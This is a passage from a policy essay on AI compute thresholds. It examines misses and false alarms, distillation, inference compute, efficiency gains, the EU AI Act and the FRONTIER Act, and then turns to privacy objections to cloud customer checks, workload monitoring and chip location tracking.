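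Hooker's clearest example is the 10^23 threshold that Biden's order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded it about sixfold, and several others came within a factor of ten, yet she saw no sign that these models were much riskier than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds in general but were unsure about this one. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, so a low threshold could cover many laboratories, and researchers know little about how such tools improve with scale.

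Developers could also have easily avoided the biology threshold by keeping biological sequences to just under half of the training data. The model would then have counted as a general one, with a threshold a thousand times higher. Hooker names Galactica-120B as a model with biological abilities that would probably have escaped this way. So the rule could raise false alarms about some biological models and miss others.

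### Misses

Hooker's main evidence that compute thresholds miss dangerous models is the progress of small models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, the best scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

These comparisons are weaker than they look because they count parameters rather than operations. The European Commission's worked examples showed that a small model can use more compute than a larger one if it trains for longer, so some of the improvement in small models may have come from extra training compute. Hooker credits better data and training methods, which surely matter too, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much each factor contributed. It also ranks models by general ability rather than danger.

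Ball and Ramakrishnan give a better example. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. It was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for the good ones. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both. OpenAI has not said how much compute these models took, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the small ones crossed 10^26.

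Distillation makes such models easier to build. A large "teacher" model generates examples, and a smaller "student" trains on them, acquiring much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as separating the abilities of the model people use from the original training run. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates 100 billion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters trains on them. Generating the examples takes about 8 × 10^22 operations, and training on them takes about 5 × 10^21. The total is less than 1% of the EU's 10^25 threshold, although training the teacher may have taken several times that threshold. A recital of the AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data toward a model's total, but it does not mention the compute used to train the teacher.

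Developers and users can also use compute when a model is answering, a stage called inference. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. None of this adds to its training compute, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the existing threshold regimes attaches a duty to inference. The paper suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers straight away might take only 10^24 with heavy use of inference. Hooker cites an earlier estimate, as do Heim and Koessler, that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, would perform like one trained with 10^26.

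This objection has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference threatens to break the whole approach of judging danger by compute, but grants that a model like GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Owners of larger models can apply the same techniques, so the ranking of models may not change much. Inference also costs money every time it is used, which discourages widespread misuse more than it would discourage one well-funded attacker.

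One could try to count both kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms, which for training compute T and inference compute I would be

S = a × log T + b × log I

where a and b are weights. If the weights are equal, ten times more inference makes up for ten times less training. The trouble, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* explains, is that such a score depends on how somebody is using the model. A developer who has just finished training cannot know how much compute strangers will later spend on a single question. A legal duty that begins before release can hardly rest on that figure.

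### How a threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls, ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If r is the yearly factor, an ability that takes C operations to train today will take C / r^t after t years. The table applies this formula to an ability that first takes 10^26 operations.

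| Years later | Threefold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At the slower rate, the compute needed for an ability falls from the American threshold to below the European one in a little over two years. At the faster rate, this takes less than seven months, and after two years a training run that once took a cluster a month could take about twelve minutes. Few people would trust the sixtyfold figure that far ahead, but with a range this wide, nobody setting a threshold today can say how long it will be useful.

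Compute is also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices, and cited a finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Combined with threefold efficiency gains each year, this would cut the cost of the same ability to roughly $4 million in two years. They point out that cheaper chips alone let more people build a model at a given threshold but do not make that model more dangerous.

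A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028 there would be 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26. Many of them will have abilities that officials have known about for years. The regulator then has two reasonable aims that no single threshold can meet. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for AI, describes a regulator who wants to raise an ageing threshold to reduce the workload, but also to lower it to keep covering every potentially dangerous model.

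How far the threshold should fall depends on whether an ability stays equally dangerous. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how quickly it should fall, since society may learn to defend itself. This seems plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, where better defences may take years to build. *The Closing Window* adds that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible at any threshold if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

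### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede most of this. They write that compute correlates with a model's loss (its error in predicting text), which correlates with ability, which in turn correlates with risk. Because each link is imperfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They defend using it only to decide which models officials should examine more closely, and say that tests and risk assessments should then determine what the developer has to do.

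For that first job, they argue, compute has advantages that better measures of danger lack. A developer can estimate it before training begins, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to budget for the run. Officials can therefore ask about security while the model is still being trained. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold leaves out students, academics and most start-ups. A cloud provider can check the figure from its records of chip use without seeing the code, data or weights. Developers also have trouble evading the threshold by using less compute, because with the same methods, that generally produces a weaker model.

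Suppose 10 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a threshold selects 50 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Officials then examine 50 models instead of 1,000 and still find most of the dangerous ones. The developers of the other 42 have to do some paperwork and testing, and can then go back to work. Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what to examine. Heim and Koessler cite the American Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and only then carries out a full assessment.

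A crude measure should therefore trigger only light duties that officials can later remove, and stricter duties need higher thresholds or better evidence. Casper and colleagues reach the same conclusion by distinguishing process rules from substantive ones. They add that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well.

This answers the complaint about false alarms, because the second stage can correct them, but it does not correct misses. In the example, two dangerous models never reach the second stage, and officials would have to examine 950 more models to find them. The strength of the answer therefore depends on how many dangerous models fall below the line. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and thought later improvements were unlikely to let a model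 skip several generations. Those predictions have not held up well, since OpenAI released o1 and o1-mini within months.

They also advised counting only the main training run, because later stages usually took about 1% as much compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 industry observers put those stages at 10 to 20% of total compute and expected the share to grow. A developer whose main run took 8.5 × 10^25 operations would cross 10^26 in total if later stages made up 20% of the total, but not if they made up 10%.

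Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that a legal definition of training compute would have to settle. Does a failed run count if the developer restarts it from a saved copy? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training? What if a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold? They think lawmakers could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have reason to choose whichever reading kept them below the threshold. A model many times above the threshold, though, would be covered under any of these readings.

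In practice, compute has so far been a better filter for dangerous models than the theory suggests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued, when GPT-4 was still the standard of comparison, that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. The models that later did best in AISI's simulated attacks came from Anthropic and OpenAI, as did the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A threshold of 10^26 would very probably apply to both companies. There is no well-known case of a severe new danger appearing first in a small developer's cheap model, but evaluators spend most of their time on the leading companies and might have missed one.

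A compute threshold could also provide early warning even after it no longer reliably covers every dangerous model. If a new ability tends to appear first in the largest models, and distillation or better methods later reproduce it with less compute, then officials who examine the largest models will see it early. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, they would have about two years before the ability took a tenth as much compute; at sixtyfold, they would have about seven months. This is a good reason for prompt reporting, but a much weaker reason to expect that covering only the largest models will prevent the harm.

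### Other ways to decide whom to examine

The Center for Data Innovation wanted thresholds based on performance, and Heim and Koessler agree that tests of what a model can do are closer to danger than compute is. But they point out that a developer cannot test a model before it exists, so a trigger based on tests comes too late for any duty during training. Such a trigger is also circular, because a company would have to test its model thoroughly to find out whether the law required it to test. Small changes in wording can alter a model's results, a model that fails a test may still have the ability, and a company hoping to escape regulation could arrange for its model to do badly. The Center praised draft federal guidelines for judging risk by ability, but those guidelines help developers assess models and do not settle who must report.

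The NSA's test of cyber skill under the June 2026 order resembles a performance trigger, but it can work there because developers cooperate. Tests also go out of date, as AISI's longest hacking tasks already have.

Estimating risk directly would be better still if anyone could do it reliably. Heim and Koessler think such estimates are too immature to be the sole basis for a decision, because past data is scarce and things can go wrong in a vast number of ways. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that risk, capability and compute thresholds cannot replace one another, since each has a different function. Another measure, effective compute, adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms and would in principle solve the ageing problem. But researchers disagree about which performance test to use for the adjustment, and a company that published the figure might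 reveal how far its methods had advanced.

Hooker's own remedy is a threshold that adjusts automatically. Officials would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10%. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and rises as people earn more. The approach would keep the workload predictable and always give officials some models to examine. However, officials would need data on all the models to rank them, so many more developers would have to report. A developer could not be sure whether it was covered until the others had reported. A fixed share also has no connection to the number of dangerous models. If 200 of 1,000 models were dangerous, examining the top 10% would miss at least half of them.

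Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI research or on compute exceeds some amount, instead of using the model to decide who is covered. They count five to ten American firms that build frontier systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that AI models change too quickly to be the basic unit of regulation, while the corporation is likely to last. A rule based on the company would have covered o1-mini, because OpenAI made it. It would also allow rules on matters not tied to a particular model, such as how a firm guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by employees.

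Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree with Heim and Koessler less than they first appear to. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that nobody has found a model-based trigger that tracks danger better than compute. Heim and Koessler favor compute partly because it tracks cost, so a high compute threshold was always to some extent a test of a company's resources.

But spending is also a proxy. It works well for a small model from a large company, but badly when a small company obtains a large model's abilities, for instance by distilling or modifying a model whose weights anyone can download. Ansari notes that fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally, so a group that does this could stay far below any sensible spending threshold. A company trigger therefore catches some of the cases Hooker says a compute threshold misses, but not the hardest ones.

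### What drafters have done

The EU's AI Act uses compute as evidence about a model rather than as the definition of a dangerous one. The heavier duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has these capabilities, but it addresses false alarms by letting the provider try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale danger. Heim and Koessler read the definition as a moving standard because it refers to the most advanced models, so a model above 10^25 operations could in time fall behind and escape the heavier duties.

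Because the threshold can miss dangerous models, the Act also lets the European Commission designate models below it as posing systemic risk, case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes. The Commission's criteria include the model's size, data quality, abilities and reach, and it presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use the model. It can also raise or lower the threshold as algorithms improve. But the Commission has to know enough about a model to designate it, and the provider of a model below the threshold has no duty to send a systemic-risk notification. The lighter documentation duties on all general-purpose models give officials some information to start from.

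American drafters have added cost tests to the compute threshold. An amendment to California's vetoed SB 1047 would have limited the bill to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. A cost test automatically raises the compute threshold, because the same money buys more operations every year. It protects small developers from rules meant for frontier developers but does nothing about dangerous models that are cheap to train.

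The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a compute threshold with something close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's company test. It has three tiers, and each higher tier carries the duties of those below it. The Act counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies, which makes it harder to avoid a tier by dividing a business.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties added |
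|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain an independent verification organization |

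The tiers follow Heim and Koessler's advice that heavier duties should have higher thresholds. But under the revenue tests, a laboratory with rich backers, no product and almost no revenue could spend $2 billion on AI and stay in the lowest tier. The bill also adopts the company-based idea only in part. Spending determines which companies must write a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only their frontier models, those above 10^26 operations. A large company could release a small, capable model like o1-mini and leave it out of the framework.

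The bill would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider at least every two years whether an increase was warranted. Yet the bill would also require the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking advances in algorithms into account. Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If an ability that takes 10^26 operations when the bill passes takes 1.1 × 10^25 by the first review, the Under Secretary could only leave the compute threshold where it is or raise it.

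The argument for this design is decent, because a power to lower thresholds would let an agency extend its own reach to start-ups and universities, and developers would have to plan for that possibility. Congress could still lower the thresholds itself, but it is slow. In the meantime, an agency that can only raise them could exempt harmless models but could not add dangerous ones that fall below the threshold. The EU's approach would be a reasonable middle course, since officials could designate a particular model, with reasons, without covering every model of the same size.

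Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power applies to frontier models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Heim and Koessler would use compute, a crude measure, only to decide whom to examine, but under the bill it would also limit what the government could stop. If a developer trained a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations, the Secretary could not use this power against it, however clear the danger had become.

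## The objection that compute reporting is surveillance

To enforce a compute threshold, someone has to find out who has crossed it. Some opponents object to collecting this information more than to anything officials might do afterwards. They argue that using a lot of computing power is legal, and that a company or researcher who has done nothing wrong should not have to account for it to the government.

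The strength of this objection depends on whom officials would watch and what they would see. The debate often treats four different practices as one. In self-reporting, a developer tells officials about its own training run, as in the quarterly notices that BIS proposed in September 2024. Under a customer identification duty, companies that rent out computing power, known as cloud providers, must establish who their customers are. In workload monitoring, the provider also watches how customers use the machines, at least closely enough to tell a training run from other work. In chip reporting, a chip or the software around it transmits the chip's location or a count of the work the chip has done.

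| Practice | Whom it exposes | What officials could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | A few large developers | Whatever the developer writes in its report |
| Customer identification | Anyone who rents computing power | Names, addresses, payment details, times of access |
| Workload monitoring | Renters of computing power, or only the largest of them | The kind and amount of work |
| Chip reporting | Every owner or user of a covered chip | Location, or the number of operations |

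The objection gets stronger with each row. A developer that files its own report knows what it has disclosed, but a cloud customer does not write the record about itself and may not know who has read it. Workload monitoring continues for as long as the customer rents the machines, and it reveals more about the work itself. Chip reporting could follow the hardware to every later owner, including people who never dealt with a cloud provider. This ranking is rough, since a signal that gives only the country a chip is in reveals less than a payment record does. Chip reporting comes last mainly because a chip could also count operations or, with further changes, block its own use.

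### The cloud rule of January 2024

The main American proposal for customer identification came eight months before the one on developers' notices, and it began as a response to a problem that had little to do with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that foreign hackers rented American servers, attacked from them and quickly moved on to others, while foreign resellers of the same services might keep no record of who was renting. Trump had ordered customer checks on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. Biden's order of October 2023 added reports on AI training, and the customer identification proposal covered both the checks and the reports.

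AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required every American company that rents out basic computing infrastructure, even on a free trial, to work out which of its customers were foreign. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect a name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It would also have had to log the internet (IP) address, date and time of each visit to the account, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Among other protections, the proposal limited the sharing of these records with outsiders. Providers with a good enough programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identification duty.

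The part on AI gave a provider 15 days to report any deal with a foreign person that could lead to training a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The report had to include the customer's personal and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, the customer's methods of protecting the weights, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model to later rules, so nobody could tell in 2024 how many customers the duty would cover.

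A provider had to report once it had "knowledge" of such a deal, which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. A wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison. The reporting section did not require providers to inspect customers' work, but a company facing that penalty has good reason to look closely and to report when in doubt. As drafted, the AI duty would probably have led providers to monitor their customers as well as identify them.

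Business and civil-liberties groups, which seldom agree about technology regulation, found the same legal flaw in the proposed rule. Vincent Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, pointed to the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that forbids providers to disclose customer records without legal process, the customer's consent or another narrow exception. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that the rule would compel exactly the disclosures that the act prohibits. This was a serious problem for the proposal, because an agency cannot override a statute with a regulation. It matters less for compute reporting in general, because Congress could write an exception and a developer that reports its own training run is not disclosing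 anyone else's records.

CDT also pointed out that a provider cannot identify its foreign customers without asking its American ones for proof. A rule aimed at foreign hackers would therefore have required Americans to show documents or other evidence to rent a server, and this is the complaint about the proposal that best fits the word "surveillance".

The Chamber also had more practical complaints. It argued that identity checks mostly burden honest customers, because skilled hackers steal real customers' credentials and so appear to be American. It also expected European regulators, already suspicious of American access to European data, to treat the rule as a reason to favour European cloud companies. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked that providers be allowed to rely on their customers' own certifications about AI models. Providers would then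 not have to look into anyone's work, but their reports would only repeat their customers' self-reports.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wanted Commerce to separate the two parts. They supported customer identification despite its limitations, but advised holding back the AI monitoring provisions until allies had adopted matching rules. Otherwise, they warned, developers with good and bad intentions alike would have a reason to rent from foreign providers. They also thought BIS had not explained clearly enough which risks the monitoring was meant to address. Their reasons concern effectiveness. Someone concerned only with privacy might choose the opposite order, because identification affects every customer, while training reports affect far fewer, though they reveal much more about each one.

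Neither part took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the basis for the AI reports, but he left his own 2021 order on customer checks in place. California's SB 1047 would have put a similar duty on operators of computing clusters, but the state's later law dropped it.

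The US government has since imposed customer checks through export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires an export licence for advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. A seller that wants to show it didn't know this must obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) adds that a data centre's refusal to provide these details counts against the seller. It puts the threshold for significant computing power at about 758 H100 chips, less than 1% of the number needed to train a model with 10^26 operations in a month.

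The text of the November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, and the rule changes nothing for most Americans. It therefore requires more information about who rents chips in Malaysia than about who rents them in Virginia. Its official purpose is to stop foreign companies from getting around export controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

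### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects people, and to some extent companies, against unreasonable searches of their papers. Some opponents of compute reporting argue that a company's computing records are its papers, so forcing the company to hand them over is a search. A search normally requires a warrant, or at least a chance for a judge to consider the demand before the company complies. These opponents conclude that a reporting rule violates the amendment because it provides neither.

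The best precedent for this view is City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. But the hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the register, and the Court indicated that an administrative subpoena would be enough. An agency can issue such a subpoena without a judge's approval, but the recipient can contest it in court before complying.

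A cloud provider with a customer list is in much the same position as a hotel with a guest register. CDT understood the 2024 proposal to make the records available to Commerce on demand. The enforcement section let a provider object to a penalty in writing, but the department itself would have decided on the objection. If officials had used the rule to demand customer lists on the spot, Patel would have been an obstacle, though drafters could remove that obstacle by letting providers go to court before complying. Patel is much less useful against a quarterly notice, because the developer doesn't have to respond on the spot. It has 30 days to answer questions, which gives it time to ask a court whether it must.

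In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location data from phone companies without a warrant. Courts had generally assumed that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they share with a business, but the Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that obtaining the data was a search. By analogy, an individual who rents a server might claim protection for the provider's records. The claim is strongest for the log of IP addresses, which over several years could show when a person works and roughly where.

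The case would still be hard to win. Chief Justice Roberts called the Carpenter decision narrow, left the older rulings on bank records in place and did not consider collection for foreign affairs or national security. Lower courts have mostly declined to extend the decision to IP addresses. The foreign customers who were the rule's main targets would have had even less chance, because the Court held in United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990) that the Fourth Amendment does not cover searches of a foreigner's property abroad. Self-reporting the number of operations in a company's training run reveals nothing about anyone's private life.

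### The comparison with banks

When announcing the cloud proposal, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defended it by pointing out that similar checks already exist in other industries. The most familiar are in banking, where banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Supreme Court upheld this requirement in California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), rejecting the banks' claim that reporting was an unreasonable search. The Court reasoned that companies have no absolute right to conduct their business in secret, and that the reports covered unusually large transactions about which the banks already had most of the information.

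Both reasons apply to a developer that reports a training run. The run is unusually large, and the developer has already estimated the compute to budget for it. The developer is also reporting on itself, whereas a bank reports on its customers. If the Constitution allows bank reporting, it very probably allows a compute notice.

But Shultz is a weaker precedent for rules that expose customers than its supporters tend to assume. The Court did not decide whether reports of domestic transactions violated depositors' own rights, because no depositor in the case claimed to have made a transaction large enough to report. Justices Powell and Blackmun, whose votes the majority needed, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

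Cash reporting also reaches far more people and businesses than compute reporting. The Treasury received more than 20 million cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year, many of them about ordinary people and small shops. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds in 2024, which would mean at most 60 notices a year at four per company. A critic of bank surveillance can therefore accept compute notices without contradiction.

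The cloud rule, by contrast, had no threshold for customer identification. A foreign student who rented a single H100 chip for a year would use about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, one 6,500th of the American threshold, and would still have had to provide a home address and card number. Banks also check the identity of everyone who opens an account, so the bank analogy is accurate here. Whether it reassures or alarms people will depend on whether they think bank rules are reasonable.

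Voci rejected the analogy for another reason. Banks work under international agreements and shared standards for checking customers' identities, while foreign cloud companies generally don't check them. A person refused by one bank will face much the same questions at the next, but a cloud customer who dislikes the questions can rent from a foreign company. This supports CSET's advice to secure allies' cooperation first.

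Bank reporting also shows how a narrow rule can widen without anyone amending it. The threshold stayed at $10,000 for more than half a century, although that sum was worth about $80,000 in today's money when the reports began. A fixed compute threshold will also cover more activity as compute gets cheaper, but it starts much further from what ordinary people spend. On the price trend that Heim and Koessler cite, 10^26 operations will not cost as little as $10,000 until about 2050.

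### What a provider can tell without reading anything

A cloud provider knows a lot about its customers without opening their files. It has to record how many chips each customer used, of what type and for how long, in order to bill them. It also tracks power and network traffic to run the data center. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and his co-authors considered how providers could use such records to help regulators. Ansari reports that they rated this kind of data collection "highly feasible", since providers already do much of it to bill customers and catch fraud.

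Suppose a customer rents 40,000 H100 chips for 60 days. At the working speed in the European Commission's example, that is enough for 10^26 operations. The provider can calculate this from the invoice, but the invoice doesn't show whether the customer trained one model or ten, or did something else. A company that uses 10,000 of the same chips for a year to answer its users' questions will perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations without training anything.

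The Chamber made a similar point when it asked Commerce to count only compute used within a limited period, such as three months. It suggested reporting when a foreign customer uses a specific amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations, on export-controlled chips within that period. The provider would report the amount of compute and the type of hardware, but not the customer's training methods or security practices, which it usually can't see. The Chamber wanted the identification duty removed altogether, so its willingness to accept this much suggests that a provider's report could be useful without being very intrusive.

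To separate training from other work, a provider also has to analyse how the machines run. Ansari describes classifiers that used signs such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. None of this requires reading the customer's data. However, no one has systematically tested the method on customers who try to disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer splits a run among several providers.

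Even a classifier with 95% accuracy would wrongly flag many customers if providers screened everyone. Suppose the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, and 100 of a provider's 10,000 customers are training AI models. It will find 95 of those and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. If the provider first uses its bills to select the 50 customers with enough chips to approach the threshold, the classifier will misjudge only two or three. A high threshold therefore protects privacy as well as small businesses. Ansari describes a similar proposal by Egan and Heim, in which providers count chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, without access to customers' data or code.

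### Checking the reports

A developer that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations could report 9 × 10^25, or report nothing. If officials rely on developers' own reports, the requirement binds only honest companies. To check those reports, officials need another source of information, and sources that are harder to fool tend to expose more people or more detail. Privacy advocates and supporters of strict enforcement therefore both have a valid concern, and a government has to decide how much cheating it can tolerate in exchange for less surveillance.

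Cloud bills are the easiest check, but many of the largest developers run their own data centres, and a bill from one provider doesn't show what a customer rented from another. Electricity use is harder to hide. The 82,000-chip cluster described earlier would use about 1.4 million kilowatt-hours a day for its chips alone, at the H100's rated power of 700 watts. That is almost 400 times what Ansari reports for the training of BLOOM, a large open model from 2022. A power company would notice, but neither the company nor a regulator could tell from the meter whether the cluster was training a model, serving one or simulating the climate. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

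Tax collection is one model for managing the problem. People report their own income, officials check some returns against other records, and those who lie risk prosecution. A similar arrangement would work reasonably well for the 15 or so companies BIS had in mind. A training run that costs tens of millions of dollars shows up in budgets and contracts, and employees know about it. If a figure looks wrong, officials can demand that one company's hardware logs, and a court can review the demand as Patel requires. Protecting the secrets in those logs is a separate question of cost and confidentiality.

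Light duties for known developers, with audits when there is a reason, would not catch a developer that officials have never heard of, or one working for a hostile government. The usual suggestion is to identify every cloud customer, but determined evaders are the most likely to give false names, so watching all renters would work least well against the people it is most needed to catch. Limiting the duties to known developers would lose some coverage of rare evaders, but it would spare everyone else from being monitored.

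### Chips that give away their location

Some lawmakers hope to avoid this problem by building the check into the hardware. The most advanced proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 in response to the smuggling of American AI chips to China. It would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have obtained them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The need for the act is in dispute. Nvidia has called the diversion of its chips insignificant, but Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that three people face federal charges of conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars.

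Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading technical method. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay then limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v × t / 2

where d is the distance, v the speed of the signal and t the time between sending it and receiving the reply. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. A chip smuggled there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur by fibre. A smuggler can slow the reply down, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up.

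Checking a chip's location is hard to object to on privacy grounds. A data-centre chip stays in a rack, so locating it doesn't track a person's movements as locating the phone in Carpenter did, and the check only places the chip within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide.

Nvidia objected mostly on grounds of security and control. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a way to disable chips remotely would be a gift to hackers and would destroy trust in American technology. He contrasted such hardware controls with optional software that customers use knowingly, like a phone's lost-device finder. His argument is strong against a switch that could shut down hospitals and banks if the wrong person controlled it, but much weaker against a timed reply that uses an identity feature the chips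 already have.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, also called the bill's tracking requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could certainly comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster conceded that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

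Nvidia's later actions support his account. On 30 November, under pressure over alleged smuggling by one of its customers, the company said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the software runs on the customer's servers and sends basic information about the chips and servers to a service that Nvidia manages. The software has no built-in GPS or remote off switch. More than 100,000 chips already use it.

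This is the kind of customer-installed software that Reber defended, except that foreign neoclouds can no longer decline it. A smuggler would not install it. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply. So the claim that tracking is infeasible largely fails for cooperative customers, but Nvidia's software remains unproven against the people the bill is meant to catch.

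Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. It was not yet law. That version would have the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. According to Infobae, the bill accepts facility inspections or sworn company statements instead of a signal from the chip, so even a law about chip location need not require chips to transmit anything.

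None of this would verify a developer's report to the government. The bill concerns exported chips, so it would not affect a company training a model in Texas, and officials cannot tell from a chip's location how many operations it has performed. Counting operations would require a meter that the chip's owner cannot alter. Ansari notes that H100 chips already contain performance counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's low-level software can reach them. Purpose-built meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use, so officials could not rely on them before late 2031.

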